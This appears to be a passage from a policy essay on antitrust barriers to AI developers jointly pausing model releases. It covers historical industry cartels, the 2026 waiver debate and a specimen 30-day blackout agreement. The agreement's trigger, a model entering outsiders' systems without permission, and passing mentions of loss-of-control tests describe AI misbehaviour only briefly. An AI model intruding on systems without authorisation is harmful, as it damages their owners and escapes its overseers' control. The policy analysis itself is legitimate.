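European officials do not seem inclined to be lenient towards such an agreement. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that the EU's top enforcer sees competition as a protection against the dangers of AI. An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where they sell the same models.

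### Carmakers and pollution controls

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had used their cooperation on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop and install the equipment. The companies had presented this cooperation as a public service and shared their patents without charging royalties. According to the complaint, they agreed in 1961 that cars sold outside California would not get a device to capture engine fumes until the 1963 models, although the companies could have installed it a year earlier.

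The carmakers settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing, and a court order barred them from agreeing to delay such equipment. The case is a warning to AI developers because it concerned the pace of research and installation rather than prices, and because the companies had a respectable reason to meet.

The European Commission went further on July 8, 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. They and Daimler had held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, which let them avoid competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting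 technical development, and it reduced the fines partly for that reason.

The Commission also told the carmakers that they could set quality standards for the liquid, standardise the opening drivers poured it into and develop dosing software together. AI developers could probably agree on a common test for dangerous skills in the same way. An agreement not to release a model before a certain date, or not to make one safer than the common standard, would look more like the agreement on tank sizes.

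Both groups of carmakers agreed to protect the public less, whereas a blackout is meant to protect it more. This difference would matter under the rule of reason or the European exception, but much less if an American court held the agreement illegal in itself, because the court would not then consider the motive.

### Cigarette advertising

The American tobacco companies wanted to end their broadcast advertising together and asked for antitrust protection first. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission had ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give significant time to warnings about smoking. The warnings were effective, but a company that gave up television advertising on its own would have lost customers to the others. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee on the industry's behalf that the manufacturers would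 end their broadcast advertising by September 1970 if Congress protected them from antitrust suits.

Congress chose to ban the advertising instead of exempting the companies from antitrust law. The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act, which President Nixon signed on April 1, 1970, made it illegal to advertise cigarettes on radio or television after January 1, 1971. Because the law bound every manufacturer, none could resume advertising if it changed its mind, and complying could not be treated as a conspiracy. Radio stations, which lost the revenue, challenged the ban in court and failed.

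AI developers could ask Congress as a group to order a blackout. In a 1961 case about railways and truckers, the Supreme Court held that competitors who jointly lobby for a law do not violate the Sherman Act, even if the law would hurt their rivals. The developers would risk antitrust liability only if they began the blackout by agreement before Congress acted.

The ban was less good for public health than it might seem. The warnings largely disappeared from television along with the advertisements, the companies moved their spending to magazines and billboards, and Americans smoked slightly more per adult over the next three years. The manufacturers saved money, and new brands lost their best way to reach customers. Supporters of an AI blackout should expect companies to shift their effort similarly, and should examine what the leading companies would save.

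It was also slow, with more than 17 months passing between Cullman's offer and the last advertisement, even though the industry wanted the law. If AI capability doubles every four months, it would double four times in that time. Congress can act much faster in an emergency, as it did with the banks in 1933, but developers who wanted a statute for use after an accident would need Congress to pass it beforehand.

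### The waiver dispute of 2026

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A footnote quoted by Holland & Knight mentions government mediation or "waivers of antitrust restrictions". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes the request as narrow and limited to safety measures. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

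OpenAI thinks the companies can start without an antitrust exemption. According to Business Today, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver but that the companies did not need it to work together on safety. Altman also said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption, though he would still welcome a federal framework, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

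FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* dates his criticism to September 15. Stanley Woodward, who was then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet with any developer that had a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said companies need no exemption because the law does not forbid legitimate cooperation on safety.

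These officials and OpenAI are probably right about joint testing, shared warnings and common technical standards, but that does not settle whether companies may agree to withhold products. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the government reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. According to Mondaq, the statement does not necessarily cover coordinating the pace of development or the timing of releases. Amodei's request makes more sense for a blackout than for most of the other safety work the companies have discussed.

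David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, told Amodei and Altman on September 13 to go ahead and slow down. "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," he wrote, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. This is good advice for a company acting alone, but he added that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it", and section 1 covers such an agreement.

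An adviser's encouragement would not protect AI developers in court. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for approval that they had not followed.

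Private lawsuits are already a real risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new suit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress. A court may reject the accusation, but the companies were sued before they had agreed on any blackout.

Critics of the waiver also worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the limits on everyone's progress. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. These objections are strong against a broad, permanent exemption. A waiver for one 30-day stop, with published terms and a fixed expiry date, would give the large companies much less to exploit.

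### What the government could offer now

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently expects to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable letter would make prosecution unlikely, but it would not bind state governments, private plaintiffs or a later administration.

New guidelines could help in much the same way. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the government's guidance on cooperation among competitors in December 2024. The agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026 but had issued nothing by the summer. Mondaq reports that the Justice Department was considering updated guidance in the autumn. The old guidelines would not have been enough for a blackout. In them, the agencies promised to leave most collaborations alone if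 the participants had no more than 20% of the market, and a blackout among such small companies would be pointless.

The executive branch has one stronger tool, section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence in antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Approving an agreement to withhold products would be an unusual use of a law meant to secure supplies, although the government could argue that the agreement's purpose was to protect critical infrastructure from attack.

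Congress could also pass a specific exemption. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one that would let companies exchange "information or assistance" to prevent or investigate the risks of frontier models. Felstead supports the draft, which follows a 2015 law on cybersecurity. It would protect a company that warned its rivals about an accident, but it does not clearly protect a promise to stop.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes to coordination leave companies more room than the debate over a waiver suggests. Lawyers had not settled the matter by mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether an agreement to slow new capabilities was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

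### Five routes to a blackout

| Route | Who is bound | Penalty | Likely speed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel announcements | Nobody | Loss of reputation | Days | Any company can resume when it likes |
| Industry standards body | Members | Expulsion or loss of certification | Months | Competition law, if the body controls release dates |
| Government waiver | Companies that sign | Whatever the contract provides, and loss of the waiver | Months, or longer if Congress must act | Distrust of the largest companies |
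| Statute | Every developer the law covers | Fines or a blocked model | A year or more, except in an emergency | Congress and the president |
| International agreement | Governments, which must then bind companies | Mostly diplomatic, or the others' withdrawal | Years | Checking, and distrust between the US and China |

Parallel announcements are the only route that developers could take immediately. Each would have to decide independently, without making its decision depend on how the others respond. But a company that fears being the only one to stop needs to know how the others will respond, so this route works best when all of them already want to stop, perhaps in the days after a grave accident.

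Business Today, citing The Information, reports that leading developers have been discussing an industry standards body, and that Altman told his staff it would have to be formed without the US government leading. The Indian Express quotes Amodei's similar view that companies should voluntarily set standards together while they wait for laws. Standards bodies have some protection under the research law, and Felstead suggests exploring whether an auditor shared by several developers could qualify as a standards body. The industry body could safely publish a test, but it would be limiting output if it also told members when they could release their models.

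On September 3, five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They want the companies to negotiate the framework jointly, let third parties verify it, and keep it in place until safety has overtaken the race for capability. By early December the companies had not agreed on one.

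The legislators' statement gives the companies political support but no legal protection. A state can shield companies from federal antitrust law only if it adopts a clear policy of restricting competition and actively supervises the companies. A letter from five legislators cannot meet those conditions. A jointly negotiated framework is also the riskiest of the forms Felstead considers.

The closest thing to a common commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six companies signed on September 29. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants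 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though its text says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. It would give a blackout agreement a ready list of parties and a place to negotiate, but it does not authorise the companies to agree on release dates.

### A statute

A statute removes the antitrust problem and also binds companies that would never have signed a voluntary agreement. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace development because it would bind those holdouts. OpenAI likewise wrote in June, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI.

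Amodei's five principles for such a law would apply only to frontier companies. The law would require:

- risk assessments when a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release;
- tests by the government or licensed third parties, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security;
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company;
- the waiting period before a new model may help to build better ones;
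- safety standards that rise with a model's capability.

According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei's proposed rules would let authorities block a model's training, internal use or release under clear procedures if it posed an unacceptable risk. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants the rules to be compulsory because one careless company could endanger everyone, as in aviation or medicine.

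These powers would let a regulator stop a company whose model had failed a test, but not impose a blackout, which also stops companies whose models have passed or have not yet been tested. Congress would have to grant the power to impose a blackout separately and limit it, for instance to 30 days after a serious accident.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked, and he was much less pleased with it. His *AI #191* describes the bill as similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker. Anyone comparing Anthropic's public principles with a future bill should therefore look at the wording the company actually supports.

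Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno notes. That improves the chances of a hearing for a blackout law, but Trump could still veto it. He called fears of AI a hoax in September and accepted some guardrails in November, but Bloomberg reported on November 19 that he had told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Such a law therefore seems unlikely soon unless an accident changes his mind.

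### An international agreement

The third of Amodei's four levels of international agreement is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compares to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. He argues that each side would give up little by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside the way satellites can count missiles. A 30-day stop on public releases would avoid this problem, because each government could see whether the other's companies had released anything. It would fit between Amodei's second level, joint testing before release, and his third.

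A treaty binds governments, and each must then pass rules for its own companies. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed draft, which proposes building up to a very long halt in stages. The first stages may be more useful to negotiators than the final text, since no major government currently supports a long halt.

Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30 that the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The list does not include a pause by developers, and G20 declarations are not legally binding. But an agreement on disclosing incidents would give other countries a way to learn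 promptly that something has gone wrong, which is one thing an international blackout needs.

### A specimen agreement for a 30-day release blackout

The terms below are an illustration. No company or government has proposed them, and the numbers are examples.

1. **Legal condition.** The agreement takes effect only when a US statute or a formal federal approval protects the parties from antitrust suits, including private ones. No party has to withhold a model where a court or regulator forbids it to do so.
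2. **Parties.** A schedule names the leading developers. Nobody is bound until all of them have signed. Any other developer may join on the same terms.
3. **What stops.** For 30 days, no party gives outsiders a model that it had not already released. The same applies to an update that raises a released model's score on the agreed tests by more than two points above its score on the first day.
4. **What continues.** Parties may sell and repair existing models, train new ones and use them internally. They may give unreleased models to evaluators, and to any software maintainer who meets published criteria, for testing and repairs only.
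5. **Start.** A panel of five, none of whom works for a party or owns shares in one, decides within 72 hours of a report whether an incident is serious. An incident is serious if a party's model has entered an outsider's systems without permission, or has done comparable harm. Four votes start the blackout at the next midnight, Greenwich time.
6. **Late releases.** A party withdraws any model that it released after the report.
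7. **Work.** Within five days, each party gives the panel a list of the tests and repairs that the incident calls for. On the last day it publishes which of them it has finished.
8. **Checks.** On the first day, each party gives an evaluator a fingerprint of every released model and a list of outsiders who can use unreleased ones. The evaluator reports weekly whether each party has complied, has not complied or has withheld the records needed to tell.
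9. **Confidentiality.** Parties do not tell one another their prices, customers or launch plans. They communicate about the blackout only through the evaluator or the panel, whose records are open to the Justice Department and the FTC.
10. **Breach.** A party that breaks clause 3 or 6 withdraws the model. For each day or part of a day that outsiders could use it, the party waits ten days after the blackout before releasing anything new, up to 90 days. Withholding a record from the evaluator counts as a breach for as long as it lasts.
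11. **Outsiders.** If a developer that has not signed releases a model as capable as the best one withheld, three votes of the panel can end the blackout early.
12. **End.** The blackout ends for every party after 30 days, without extension. Another cannot begin for 60 days. The agreement expires after one year.
13. **Leaving.** A party may leave on 30 days' public notice. The notice period does not run during a blackout.

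Clause 1 is the hardest to satisfy, and signing the other clauses without it would be dangerous. Clause 9 keeps the blackout from being used for ordinary collusion. The published criteria in clause 4 address a complaint about Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations exclusive access to Mythos. According to aicentral, an April analysis argued that this arrangement might itself violate section 1.

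The agreement does not give each company its own launch date after the blackout, although staggered launches would spare software maintainers a rush of new models. To stagger them, the companies would have to disclose their plans and divide up the calendar, which would be harder to defend under competition law than a common end date. If capability doubles every four months, the models released on the last day would also be about 1.2 times as capable as those released on the first, because training continues.

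The penalty in clause 10 is meant to outweigh the gain from a breach. A company that released a model on the tenth day and withdrew it 36 hours later would have to wait 20 days after the others restarted. That might not deter a company that expected one spectacular launch to win customers permanently. A fine would hurt such a company more, but the parties would first have to agree on its size.

A blackout with a fixed end date, like the one in clause 12, can end before investigators publish their findings. If someone had reported the Hugging Face incident to the panel on July 21, 2026, and the panel had taken the full 72 hours, the companies could have released new models again on August 24, two days before METR published its findings. A one-week extension would have solved this, but to grant it the panel would also need the power to decide when rivals may sell their products, and each company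 would have to trust it with that power before signing.
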